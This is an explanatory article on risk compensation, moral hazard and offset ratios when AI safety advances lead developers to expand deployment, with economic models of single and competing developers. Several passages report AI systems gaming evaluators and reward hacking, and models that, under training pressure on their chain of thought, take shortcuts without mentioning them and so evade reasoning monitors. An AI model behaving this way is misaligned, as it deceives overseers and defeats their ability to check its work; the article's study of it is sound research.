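# Risk Compensation and Moral Hazard from AI Safety Advances

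## What risk compensation and moral hazard mean for AI safety

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safety measure has made an activity safer, or has made it seem safer. Better brakes are the usual example. They shorten a car's stopping distance, and the driver gets used to this and soon drives faster or leaves a smaller gap to the car ahead. The driver has then traded part of the added safety for a quicker journey. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) quotes a 1938 paper that already argued that better brakes alone would not make driving any safer.

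AI companies face a similar choice. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. It had earlier restricted models of this class because of their hacking ability. Such safeguards reduce the harm that an average request can do. If they are also the reason many more people can use the model, the number of requests rises, and the total risk depends on which change is larger. In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) expect some response like this, because a developer that sees less risk in a system will feel comfortable using it in more settings. How large the response is, and whether it matters much, is an empirical question.

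### Four terms that people mix up

The injury researcher James Hedlund described risk compensation as the theory that people "use up" added safety through riskier actions. They need not use up all of it. Vrolix describes a choice between safety and other goods, such as speed. Like someone whose income rises, a driver with a new safety device can have more of both, and will probably drive faster and still be safer than before.

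People can only respond to a change that they notice. *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence* contrasts better brakes, which tempt drivers to go faster, with shatterproof windscreens, which do not. Vrolix reports three further conditions from Hedlund: the measure must affect the person, the person must have a motive to behave differently, and nobody must be controlling the behaviour too tightly. An AI developer knows about its own safeguards because it tests them, and it has a motive to change its behaviour because it earns money from wider release. Where the law leaves the timing of a release to the company, it is also free to act.

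The Peltzman effect is risk compensation that offsets the benefit of a safety rule. It is named after the economist Sam Peltzman, whose 1975 study of American car safety regulation found that the offset was virtually complete. Crandall and Graham (1984) disputed this result with their own estimates in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*. Peltzman reasoned that drivers accept some chance of dying in exchange for speed, so when a safety device lowers that chance, they drive faster. The theory doesn't predict how much faster.

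Risk homeostasis, which the psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed in 1982, is a much stronger claim. It holds that people have a target level of risk they are willing to accept, continually compare it with the risk they feel, and adjust their behavior until the two match. *Wealth inhomogeneity applied to crash rate theory* likens this to a thermostat. If you open a window, the heating works harder and the room returns to its set temperature. Safety measures would then have no lasting effect unless they changed the target, and the only useful AI safety work would be work that made developers less willing to accept risk. Vrolix cites critics who object that the theory does not explain how people choose their target or how anyone could measure it. Risk compensation requires no such target, and evidence that people offset part of a safety gain does not support Wilde's theory.

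Moral hazard means taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. The term comes from nineteenth-century insurance. *From moral hazard to risk-response feedback* (Jebari, Táíwò and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an owner who doesn't want their building to burn but decides against an expensive fire protection system because the building is insured. Economists usually add that the insurer cannot see what precautions the customer takes. Arnott and Stiglitz (1989) point out that a fully insured customer in this position has no incentive to avoid the accident, so insurers in competitive markets typically leave part of the loss with the customer.

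Brakes reduce danger, while insurance only changes who pays for the harm. A developer that releases a model more widely because its safeguards work is engaging in risk compensation, but if it does so because the public would pay for a disaster, that is moral hazard. *Green Moral Hazards* (Wagner and Zizzamia, 2021), a paper about climate engineering, suggests that "moral hazard" may be a misnomer for direct risk compensation, because often no higher authority shields anyone from the consequences.

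Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, objected to nearly all of this vocabulary. He argued that a term like "risk compensation" both describes an observation and explains it, when usually nobody has established the explanation. He preferred "human behavior feedback". The objection applies with some force to AI, where outsiders can see that a company released a model but rarely know why.

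These terms are also starting to be used in another sense. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) applies risk homeostasis to groups of language models and proposes that safety training shifts their bad behaviour into less visible forms. This hypothesis is about the models' behaviour, and whether it is true does not depend on what the people who build and govern them do.

### Safety advances and the people who act on them

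A safety advance is a new safeguard, evaluation or alignment technique that lowers the risk from an AI system, or that people believe lowers it.

A safeguard is a measure inside or around a model that blocks or limits harmful use or behaviour. Examples include training the model to refuse requests for help with weapons and using a separate program to screen for such requests. Tight security around the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, is also a safeguard, because anyone who steals them can remove the developer's other protections at little cost.

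Guest and colleagues use "alignment" to mean the extent to which an AI system acts as its developer intends. The best-known alignment technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they preferred.

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. Testers might check whether it can break into a computer network, or whether it misleads the person giving it instructions. The result informs a decision, but the test doesn't change how dangerous the model is.

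Senior managers at the developer decide whether to start or continue a training run, when to release the resulting model, to whom, and with which safeguards. Some developers limit their own discretion with a safety framework, a published policy on which safeguards they will apply at each level of capability. Legislators and regulators decide what a developer must do before release and whether it needs permission. Guest and colleagues call both executives and regulators "deployment decision-makers" and add that researchers and the public can influence them. Customers also make decisions, as when a hospital chooses which tasks to give a model and how carefully staff check the results. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the seat-belt argument to such operators, who may take more risks when the system has better safety features.

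These people control exposure, which is how much, how widely and at what level of capability a system is used. More exposure can mean more customers for the same model, or an earlier move to a stronger one. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) makes a similar distinction between two dangers. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in the world, and builds up month by month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. A developer can respond to better safeguards by accepting more of either hazard.

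### Four ways a safety advance can change behaviour

Suppose a developer adopts a better safeguard and, six months later, serves twice as many customers with a stronger model. This could have several quite different explanations.

The developer may have judged the risk correctly. If the safeguard makes each use less dangerous, the benefits of wider use may now outweigh its risks. Crandall and Graham made this point about drivers, describing faster driving in safer cars as a sensible trade-off. If the developer is responding rationally, its forecasts of harm should roughly match what happens later, exposure should grow more after large measured improvements than after small ones, and the developer should pull back if the safeguard stops working.

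Or the developer may have been wrong about the safeguard. Vrolix describes an older distinction between objective safety and the safety that people feel, in which accidents rise when people feel safer than they are. Guest and colleagues call the AI version a false sense of security. One of their examples is a robot that was supposed to learn to grasp objects but instead learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it looked to the human evaluators as if it was grasping. A technique can also work on today's models and fail on later ones. For this reason, Guest and colleagues think it may have been good for the world that Microsoft did not prevent its Bing chatbot from behaving badly in public in 2023, though it apparently could have done so with existing techniques. The fix might not have worked on stronger systems, and the embarrassment made people aware of the problem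 while doing little harm.

Comparing the failure rate that decision-makers expected with the rate that independent testers find would reveal mistaken confidence. If the decision-makers cut back after learning the true rate, the error was driving their behaviour.

A developer may also understand the danger and release a model anyway because most of the damage would fall on other people. Guest and colleagues note that developers might capture much of the value of their systems without bearing a proportionate share of a catastrophe. Better safeguards can temporarily worsen this problem by moving a model into what they call the dangerous valley, where release is worthwhile for the developer but not yet for society. Making the developer bear more of the loss would change its decision, but better information would not. If releases slow after a legislature makes developers liable for damage, and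 nobody has learned anything new about the models, then developers had been relying on others to bear the loss.

Crowding out happens when outside safety work leads a developer to do less of its own. For example, a public institute might publish a good method for screening requests, and a company that was about to build one might move its engineers to something else. Guest and colleagues worry that public money for alignment may replace work that companies would have done anyway, especially work that makes models more useful, which companies already have strong reasons to fund. Exposure may not change at all. To detect crowding out, researchers could check whether the developer's own safety staff, computing time and testing shrank after the outside help arrived, relative to developers that could not use it.

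These responses can easily occur together, but they are worth separating because they call for different remedies. Accurate test results help against mistaken confidence but do nothing about losses that fall on others. AI use also grows because models get better and cheaper, so a safeguard that appears just before a surge in use may have had nothing to do with it. Measuring the safeguard's effect requires a comparison with the use that would have occurred without it, which nobody observes directly.

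### When safety research makes models stronger

Safety research sometimes makes models more capable, which can raise risk even if everyone stays exactly as cautious as before. This differs from risk compensation, in which somebody decides to accept more risk, though people often discuss the two together.

Human feedback is a clear case, since researchers have used it both to make models refuse harmful requests and to make them better at summarising text. Guest and colleagues mention another, in which researchers who extended the amount of text a model can handle credited interpretability work (the study of what goes on inside a model) as a necessary inspiration. Guest and colleagues doubt that such accidental gains in capability matter much, because so many people are already trying to build stronger models on purpose. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) takes the problem more seriously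 and asks safety researchers to report how their work affects general capabilities as well as safety. Such a report would also separate the two mechanisms. If the new technique raises a model's scores on general tasks under an unchanged release policy, the research has made the model stronger, whereas if the scores stay the same and the developer releases the model more widely, the developer has changed its behaviour.

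Conversely, a gain in capability can be mistaken for a gain in safety. *Unsafe at any AUC* gives the example of a system that classifies objects more reliably and so makes fewer mistakes. *Safetywashing* (2024) warns that when a safety benchmark closely tracks general capability, stronger models will tend to score better without any special effort, and it urges developers not to claim safety progress on that basis. A developer that believes such a claim about its own model may be wrongly confident in the model's safety.

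*AI Safety* (2024) argues that a safety measure can increase harm even if nobody becomes less careful. If a climber is certain to fall eventually, chalk on her hands lets her get higher first, so the fall kills her instead of breaking a few bones. Similarly, a measure that delays an AI system's first serious failure until the system is more powerful makes the failure worse. The argument depends heavily on the failure being certain. The conclusion does not follow if safeguards can prevent the failure altogether, or if people use the extra time to learn how to survive it.

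### The offset ratio

The offset ratio is the share of the expected risk reduction that changes in behaviour cancel out. A ratio of 0 means the full reduction remains, 1 means none of it does, and anything above 1 means the safety advance has increased risk.

To calculate it, treat risk as harm per use multiplied by exposure. A safeguard cuts harm per use by a share f, and people respond by multiplying exposure by g. Risk is then g(1 − f) times its old level. Without the response it would have fallen by f, and in fact it falls by 1 − g(1 − f). Dividing the difference between these two by f gives

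offset ratio = (g − 1)(1 − f) / f

If a safeguard removes 80% of the harm per use and use doubles as a result, risk falls to 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 of its original level. This is a 60% reduction rather than the 80% the engineers expected, so the offset ratio is 20/80, or 25%. To cancel the whole gain, use would have to grow by a factor of g = 1/(1 − f), where f is the fraction of harm removed per use, which is a fivefold increase in this example.

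| Harm per use removed | Growth in use that cancels the gain | Offset ratio if use doubles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.1 times | 900% |
| 50% | 2 times | 100% |
| 80% | 5 times | 25% |
| 95% | 20 times | 5% |
| 99% | 100 times | 1% |

Weak safeguards are therefore much easier to cancel out than strong ones. A well-informed developer would be unlikely to double the use of a model because of a 10% improvement, but one that mistook it for a 90% improvement might.

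The same arithmetic applies to crowding out. Suppose an outside party supplies the 80% safeguard, use stays the same, and the developer drops its own filter, which had been halving the harm. Harm per use is then 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 of its old level, and the offset ratio is again 25%.

Other fields use the same measure under other names. Evans multiplies the safety change that engineers expect by one plus a feedback parameter, which is the negative of the offset ratio. Energy economists call the measure a rebound effect. *The Rebound Effect* (Sorrell, 2007) defines a 20% rebound as achieving only 80% of the energy savings expected from a more efficient technology, and "backfire" as an increase in energy use. The offset ratio can also be negative, if a safety measure makes people more careful. Evans suggests that fastening a seat belt might do this by reminding drivers that they could crash.

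The formula treats all uses as equally dangerous, so if the extra use involves a more capable model, g has to be larger than the increase in requests alone would suggest. The formula also needs adjusting for a catastrophe that can happen only once. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* adds up the danger over time into a cumulative hazard H, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). The factor g(1 − f) then multiplies H rather than the probability. This makes almost no difference when the probability is small. If the probability starts at 75%, though, the safeguard in the worked example would reduce it to about 24% with unchanged use and about 43% with doubled use. The offset is then 36%, compared with 25% under the simple formula.

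A more serious difficulty is that nobody has measured how much hazard a given amount of safety research removes, as the same paper acknowledges. For the largest risks, f is a guess. Nor is g a fixed property of a safeguard. Jebari and colleagues, writing about climate policy, object that talk of moral hazard treats governments like insurers, who can only decide whether a policy is worth selling given how customers will behave. A regulator can also limit exposure when it approves a new safeguard.

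### Why evaluations need separate treatment

An evaluation can affect risk only through the decisions people make after seeing the result. It does not change harm per use, so f is zero and the offset ratio is undefined.

Suppose one of ten models is dangerous, and a test has an 80% chance of catching it and never flags a safe model. For a developer that would have released all ten without the test, the chance of releasing the dangerous model falls from 100% to 20%. For a more cautious developer that would have released none, but now releases the models that pass, the chance rises from zero to 20%. The same test has increased the risk in the second case because the developer treated a pass as permission to release. The added risk may still be worth accepting, since the world gets nine useful models it would otherwise have gone without.

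Guest and colleagues count evaluations as alignment work because a bad result can stop a misaligned system from reaching the public. In this hopeful case, unlike in risk compensation, people learn that a system is more dangerous than they thought and become more careful. A safety framework can increase or reduce caution. If it requires stronger safeguards for a model that fails a test, the test adds caution. If everyone treats a pass as clearance for release, much depends on what the test can miss, and a superficial test will miss a model that has learned to look well behaved. Guest and colleagues want outside auditors to do some of the testing because an auditor has less to gain from finding that a system is safe to deploy.

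## Predicting how a single developer responds

The offset ratio depends on g, the factor by which exposure grows after a safety advance, but the formula doesn't predict g. Predicting g requires a theory of what the developer wants. Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, offers a very simple one in *Notes on risk compensation* (2024), in which a single developer with no competitors makes one decision. In his model, more safety work can make a catastrophe more likely even if the developer understands the risks perfectly.

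### The developer's choice

People outside the company have done an amount S of safety work. The developer sees this and chooses C, which covers both how capable its system is and how widely it deploys it. The system then either causes a catastrophe or turns out to be safe. Trammell calls the probability that it is safe the probability of survival, and assumes that

survival = e^(−C/S)

The probability of survival is 100% when C is zero. It falls as C rises, but more slowly when there is more safety work. The ratio C/S is a cumulative hazard, like the H in the earlier formula for a catastrophe that can happen only once.

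If the system is safe, the developer gets a benefit of C + k, where k is the value the developer places on life without the system. A catastrophe has a value of zero, so k is positive for anyone who would rather live without advanced AI than die because of it. The benefit rises linearly with C only because Trammell defines one unit of capability as whatever adds one unit to the developer's benefit.

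The developer therefore maximises

e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

The derivative with respect to C is e^(−C/S) × [1 − (C + k)/S], which is zero when C + k = S. So the best choice is

C = S − k

or C = 0 if S is smaller than k, in which case the developer deploys nothing risky. Putting the best choice back into the survival formula gives

survival = e^(−(1 − k/S))

When k is positive, k/S shrinks as S grows, so survival falls. These are the figures for k = 1:

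| Safety work S | Chosen capability C | Survival | Developer's expected benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1.2 |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 1.9 |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 4.1 |

With still more safety work, survival approaches 1/e, or about 37%.

The developer's best choice of C is the point where a small increase raises its benefit by the same percentage as it lowers the chance of survival. Doubling S halves the percentage loss in survival, so the developer raises C until the percentage gain in benefit has halved too, which happens when C + k has doubled. Since k stays the same, C has to more than double. In the table, going from S = 2 to S = 4 doubles C + k from 2 to 4 but triples C, so the hazard C/S rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

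The safety work halved the hazard per unit of capability (f = 0.5) and the developer tripled capability (g = 3), so the offset ratio is 200%. For any improvement in this model, the ratio is S/(S − k), where S is the amount of safety work before the improvement. It is exactly 100% if k is zero and higher if k is positive, though it approaches 100% as S grows. Safety work raises survival only if k is negative, which means the developer considers life without AI worse than the catastrophe. Trammell thinks a positive k is more typical.

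The developer's expected benefit rises in every row because the extra capability is worth more to it than the lost safety, so it is not being reckless by its own standards. Whether the public should welcome the trade depends on how much of that benefit it gets and how much it values life as it is.

The timing of the developer's response also matters. If the developer has already settled on C = 1 and outsiders then raise S from 2 to 4, survival rises from 61% to 78%. It drops to 47% only once the developer has had time to respond. With such a lag, which Trammell expects in practice, even safety work that eventually backfires can first bring a safer period. He also assumes that the developer does no safety work of its own, so his model does not cover crowding out.

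### When capability has a limit

The developer in the basic model can raise C forever and always gain from it. Real developers run out of chips or ideas, and beyond some point a larger system costs more than it earns. Trammell therefore adds a maximum value of C. With k = 1 and a maximum of 3, the table changes:

| Safety work S | Chosen capability C | Survival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
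| 2 | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% |
| 10 | 3 | 74% |
| 30 | 3 | 90% |

Without the limit, survival at S = 30 would be 38%. With it, survival first falls as safety work increases, because the developer starts doing things that it would otherwise have considered too dangerous. At S = 4 the developer is already doing as much as it can, so all further safety work raises survival.

Survival returns to 61%, its level at S = 2, only when S reaches 6. A single large improvement can skip the bottom of the U. If S jumps from 2 to 10, survival rises from 61% to 74% even though capability triples. Survival would have risen to 90% if the developer had not responded, and the offset ratio for the jump is 50%.

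Trammell's historical example is aircraft. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, and fewer planes would crash than do today. Early safety improvements made flying worth the risk, which led to more crashes. Once people were flying routinely, further improvements made each flight much less likely to crash. Survival in the model corresponds to total crashes, not crashes per flight, so it also matters how fast air travel grew. But airlines didn't offset the later improvements with recklessness, because even an airline that ignored safety altogether could offer only slightly cheaper tickets and save passengers a few minutes.

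Trammell contrasts this with heroin, which few people use because it is so dangerous. He suspects that if heroin were as safe as alcohol, more people would eventually use it than now drink, and it would kill more people than alcohol does. He expects the same pattern in motor racing, where going a little faster makes a driver much more likely to win.

These cases differ in restraint, the gap between what people do and what they would do if safety were no concern. Restraint also limits the offset, because g cannot be larger than the maximum value of C divided by its present value. If a safeguard halves the hazard and the developer can expand C by only 5%, the offset ratio cannot exceed 5%. If the developer can triple C, the ratio can reach 200%.

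Trammell points out that the switch from full response to none at S = 4 is too abrupt. Making planes 1% safer would presumably lead to slightly more flying or slightly more carelessness. He attributes the problem to the units. As a developer nears the point where more capability is no longer useful, each extra unit of benefit requires an ever larger increase in actual capability, which brings more danger. The developer should therefore stop a little short of that point, so it should always have room for a small response.

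### Safety work as a cut in the price of capability

We can also understand the result by treating the developer as a consumer who trades off two goods, capability and survival. More capability lowers the chance of survival, and S determines by how much. If S doubles, the developer can have twice the capability with the same chance of survival.

When one of two goods gets cheaper, a shopper usually buys more of it, but she may buy more or less of the other. In Trammell's example, the government pays for research that makes carrots cheaper. A shopper who regards carrots and potatoes as interchangeable will stop buying potatoes, whereas one who likes both in her stew may spend part of the savings on more potatoes.

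With k = 0, the developer's expected benefit is survival multiplied by capability. Economists call preferences of this form Cobb-Douglas, and a shopper with such preferences buys the same amount of potatoes whatever carrots cost. Likewise, the developer keeps survival at 37% for every value of S. A positive k makes survival and capability easier to substitute, because survival is now worth something even without capability. As S rises and each unit of capability carries less risk, the developer then gives up some survival to get more capability.

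This reasoning doesn't depend on the formula e^(−C/S). Safety work acts like a price cut on capability whenever raising it from S to S′ lets the developer multiply every level of capability C by the same factor m without changing the probability of survival P. In symbols, P(C, S) = P(mC, S′) for every C. For e^(−C/S), m is S′/S.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a different formula, in which accumulated safety knowledge S multiplies the hazard by e^(−S). In its illustrative scenario, a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the hazard at every later stage to 36% of what it would have been. If Trammell's developer faced a hazard of C × e^(−S), the factor m would be e^(S′ − S) and the best choice would be C = e^S − k. Survival would again fall as S rose if k were positive.

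Trammell also gives S/(C + S) as a survival function that meets the condition, and says that all his results hold for it. It does meet the condition, but the results need a qualification. Once S is above k, the expected benefit S(C + k)/(C + S) keeps rising with C, so no finite C is best and the developer raises C to its limit. With k = 1 and a limit of 3, survival is still U-shaped in S, but it falls abruptly from 100% to 25% as S passes 1. It then rises to 40% at S = 2 and 77% at S = 10.

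One reader of the post objected that some useful applications of AI carry no risk of catastrophe, whereas e^(−C/S) starts falling as soon as C rises above zero. Trammell replied that C = 0 can stand for the most capable system that is still completely safe. He also tried a curve that is flat at the start, 1 − C²/S. With k = 0, the developer chooses C = √(S/3) and survival is two thirds whatever S is. With k = 1, safety work that raises S from 5 to 16 still lowers survival from 80% to 75%.

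The prediction changes for safety work that helps mainly at low capability. Suppose a filter protects today's model well but would fail on a much stronger one. The filter gives the developer no new reason to build the stronger model, and it makes keeping the current one more attractive. Trammell describes this as lowering the price of survival. However, no safety measure can do this at every level of capability. Survival at C = 0 is already 100%, so the measure's benefit must start at zero and grow with capability over some range.

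### When the developer is wrong about safety

So far the developer has known exactly how dangerous its system is. Suppose instead that it believes people have done twice as much safety work as they really have. It then chooses C = 2S − k. With S = 4 and k = 1, it picks a capability of 7, while a well-informed developer would pick 3. It expects a 42% chance of survival but has only a 17% chance, compared with 47% for the well-informed developer.

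This kind of mistake increases the danger throughout but doesn't change the direction of the effect. The true probability of survival is now e^(−(2 − k/S)), which for k = 1 falls from 22% at S = 2 to 15% at S = 10. One commenter thought that developers and safety researchers want much the same things and mostly disagree about the size of the risk, and that a model built on preferences therefore misses the real dispute. Trammell doubted that their preferences are so similar but accepted that beliefs might matter more. He replied that the logic of compensation still holds if the two sides disagree by a constant proportion.

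It matters more if the developer misjudges how much each additional piece of safety work helps. Suppose it perceives the hazard as C/S^z, while the true hazard is still C/S. With z = 2, it overestimates the value of extra work and chooses C = S² − k. For k = 1, survival is 22% at S = 2 and only 2% at S = 4. With z = ½, it underestimates that value. For the same k, survival never falls below 78% and rises from S = 4 onwards, even with no limit on capability.

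A cap on C also limits the damage that overconfidence can do. If C cannot exceed 3, the developer that believes S is twice its true value makes the same choice at S = 4 as one that knows the true value, because both choose the maximum. But at S = 2, the well-informed developer chooses C = 1 and has a 61% chance of survival, while the overconfident one chooses C = 3 and has a 22% chance.

Google's work on its Gemini 4 Argon model illustrates how a developer could mistakenly believe its model has become safer. Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour such as reward hacking, in which a model uses a shortcut to get a good score without properly doing the task. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run in which the training signal also acted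 on the written reasoning. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but the proportion of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions over the same period. In a comparable run where the training signal did not depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop in mentions. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that a reader of the reasoning would have missed rose from 11 to 46.

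A manager who saw only the 61% fall might conclude that the hazard had dropped to 39% of its old level, as if S had become 2.6 times as large. In Trammell's model with k = 1 and a true S of 2, a developer with that belief would raise C from 1 to about 4.1, and survival would fall from 61% to 13%. Google's researchers avoided this mistake by also counting the unmentioned shortcuts, and the run they analysed was not part of any production model.

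Some released models have gone through similar training by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" is chain of thought, the written reasoning) reports that Anthropic exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's reasoning to the training reward. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. For a while, Anthropic therefore had less reason to trust the models' reasoning than it thought, though this doesn't establish that any of them learned to hide shortcuts. A missing test can also lead a developer to trust a model's reasoning more than it has reason to. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this when Google released it, because the relevant benchmark did not exist yet.

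### How much restraint developers show

The most important objection in the comments on Trammell's post is that developers may not be holding back. One reader saw no "meaningful restraint" in 2024 and thought the world might carry on at nearly full speed until AI brought either triumph or disaster. In that case developers are on the right-hand side of the U, where they have no room to speed up in response to safety work, so the work is almost pure gain.

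Trammell largely agreed about the present. He thought the systems of the time were neither capable enough nor dangerous enough for safety concerns to hold developers back much. He expected these concerns to restrain developers more later, when a system might offer enormous benefits if it worked and carry a large risk of catastrophe if it didn't. He expected risk compensation to be stronger then too.

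One test of whether a developer is holding back for safety's sake is how it would respond if all AI safety research stopped tomorrow. A developer that is holding back, and counting on that research to let it go further, should slow down. If it would continue at the same pace, it is probably already going as fast as it can, and more safety research would not speed it up either.

By this test, restraint on the speed of research still looks weak in late 2026. On 29 September the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that it sets no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. Companies also say they could lose their lead to a rival if they slow down, and this pressure can stop a developer from slowing down even if it would choose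 to do so without rivals.

Gan's scenario supports the view that safety work is still very valuable under these conditions. It starts with a 75% chance of catastrophe and companies that devote 5% of their computing power to safety. Requiring every company to devote 25% lowers the chance to about 54%, even though they keep racing. The inputs are assumptions rather than estimates of real risk, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size.

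Google's release of Argon suggests that restraint on release timing can also be small. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on 30 September as "rolling out soon", and on 13 October Kavukcuoglu announced that it was open to everyone. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the thirteen-day wait was for safety, but even if all of it was, Google had little restraint to give up. In Gan's scenario, a company's computing power doubles every six months, so it grows by about 5% in thirteen days. Computing power is only a rough stand-in for C, but on that measure a safeguard that halved the hazard and led Google to drop the whole delay would have an offset ratio of around 5%.

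Restraint over who may use the most dangerous capabilities is harder to dismiss. Anthropic earlier restricted models of Claude Fable 5's class, and Google's safety report for Argon includes a trusted-access programme called Fairwind alongside the model's general safeguards. A developer that limits a capability to selected users can expand access a great deal. If it responds to a new safeguard by going from a thousand users to a million, g could be as high as 1,000. At that value, the safeguard would have to remove 99.9% of the harm per use to keep total harm from rising.

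The objection therefore still seems mostly right about how fast companies train new models, but much less so about whom they allow to use particular abilities. The same commenter gave another reason for optimism, which applies even if restraint becomes common. When developers disagree about the danger, the one that sees the least risk is likely to press ahead, whatever the others do. Much safety research shows how these systems fail and how much existing methods help, which brings developers' estimates of the danger closer together. This could keep the most overconfident developer from going furthest, even while it makes the more cautious ones a little bolder.

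## Adding competition between developers

Trammell's single developer weighs capability against survival and has no competitors. Real developers also want to stay ahead of one another, so each can use a safety advance to take more risk and gain on its rivals. A developer that would rather keep the extra safety may give it up because it fears falling behind others that might not keep theirs.

### The safety-performance tradeoff

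Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe modelled this problem in a 2022 working paper. Modeling Cooperation, a group that worked with Trager to turn the model into a web app, introduces the model with a hypothetical case. Suppose researchers find a way to align many AI systems with little loss of performance, and every company and government learns how to use it. The puzzle is why the systems companies deploy a few years later could be just as risky as before.

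In the model, each firm chooses a point on a curve that gives the highest performance it can reach at each level of safety. Higher performance improves its chance of beating its rivals, provided that no disaster happens first. A safety discovery shifts the curve, so that a system with the same performance is now safer. But each firm can also move along the new curve to a more powerful, riskier system. If one does, the others fall behind unless they follow, and the added risk can cancel the whole safety gain.

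A small example shows how. Two identical firms choose performance levels p₁ and p₂, and the chance that no disaster happens is e^(−(p₁ + p₂)/S), where S is again the amount of safety work. Each firm's chance of winning is its share of total performance, a rule that Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, also use. Winning is worth 1, and a disaster costs each firm d on top of the lost prize. When the firms are level, the best choice for each is

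p = S / (2 + 4d)

If S doubles, so does p, and survival stays at e^(−1/(1 + 2d)) however much safety work people do. The offset ratio is exactly 100%. The extra performance gives neither firm an advantage, since each still has a 50% chance of winning.

The gain remains once firms reach the performance boundary, where going further is impossible or too expensive. Suppose p cannot exceed 1 in the example. Careless firms count only the lost prize as harm from a disaster (d = 0), while careful firms also count additional harm equal to the prize's value (d = 1).

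| Safety work S | Careless firms: performance | Careless firms: survival | Careful firms: performance | Careful firms: survival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 37% | 0.17 | 72% |
| 2 | 1 | 37% | 0.33 | 72% |
| 4 | 1 | 61% | 0.67 | 72% |
| 6 | 1 | 72% | 1 | 72% |
| 12 | 1 | 85% | 1 | 85% |

Going from S = 2 to S = 4 raises survival by 24 percentage points if the firms are careless but doesn't change it if they are careful. Modeling Cooperation also concludes that small safety advances may help most where firms are least cautious. Careless firms are already going as fast as they can, so they can't respond to an advance by speeding up. Careful firms have been holding back, and a small advance lets them speed up, which can cancel its benefit. Only a large advance, such as one from S = 2 to S = 12, is sure to help in both cases.

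The result concerns the value of additional safety work and is no reason to prefer careless firms. In the table, careless firms are never safer than careful ones, and they need six times as much safety work to reach the 72% that careful firms had from the start. The result also assumes that the boundary stays fixed. Modeling Cooperation notes that a safety discovery might lead researchers to new technologies that push the boundary outwards, in which case even careless firms would compensate somewhat, though probably less than firms far from the boundary.

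### Whether competition can make a safety advance backfire

Modeling Cooperation accepts that, in the model, a safety advance can raise total risk, but calls this "highly unlikely to apply in practice". *Notes on risk compensation* concludes that more than full compensation "should sometimes be expected". Both sources expect compensation to be partial in most cases, but they differ over how unusual the conditions for a net rise in risk are.

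Modeling Cooperation names two such conditions. The advance has to work at every level of performance, and performance has to determine the winner in a particular way. The example above meets the first condition, but its offset stops at 100% because firms compete on their share of total performance, which makes an extra unit worth less when both firms are already advanced. Under a rule like Gan's, only the size of the lead matters, and each extra unit multiplies a firm's odds of winning by the same factor. If that factor is e (about 2.7), careless firms in the example stay at zero while S is below 2 and jump to the boundary once it exceeds 2. The safety work then backfires, as survival drops from 100% to 37%.

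Trammell finds a net rise in risk even without competition, because the developer in his model values capability for its own sake and can always get more of it. He also points out that a safety measure's benefit must grow with capability over some range, which makes Modeling Cooperation's first condition less unusual than it sounds. But that range can be short, as with a filter that fails on much stronger models.

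So a net rise in risk requires both an advance that keeps working on systems far beyond current ones and firms that still have a lot of room to expand. The second requirement is harder to meet in a race, because competition tends to make firms use up that room before the advance arrives.

Gan's scenario gives a rough idea of the offset when companies still have some room to race faster. Under the rule that raises every company's safety share to 25%, the three racing companies increase capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power, the most the rule allows. The chance of catastrophe therefore falls from 75% to only 54%. If capability research had stayed at 50%, the chance would have fallen to about 46% under Gan's formulas, so the faster race cancels roughly a quarter of the expected reduction.

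A discovery that makes safety research 25% more productive has a similar result. It would lower the chance of catastrophe to 63% if the companies kept the same speed. Instead, they raise research to 61% of computing power, which by the formulas puts the chance at about 66% and again offsets about a quarter of the gain. The offset is modest because extra research saves little time. Even raising research's share of computing power from 50% to 75% shortens the most dangerous period of development only from 18 months to about 16. In this scenario, at least, companies can race hard and still keep most of a safety gain.

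### Safer mistakes and faster safety research

Some safety advances make it less dangerous to get ahead of what researchers know how to control, while others help researchers catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that the two kinds have opposite effects on the race between developers.

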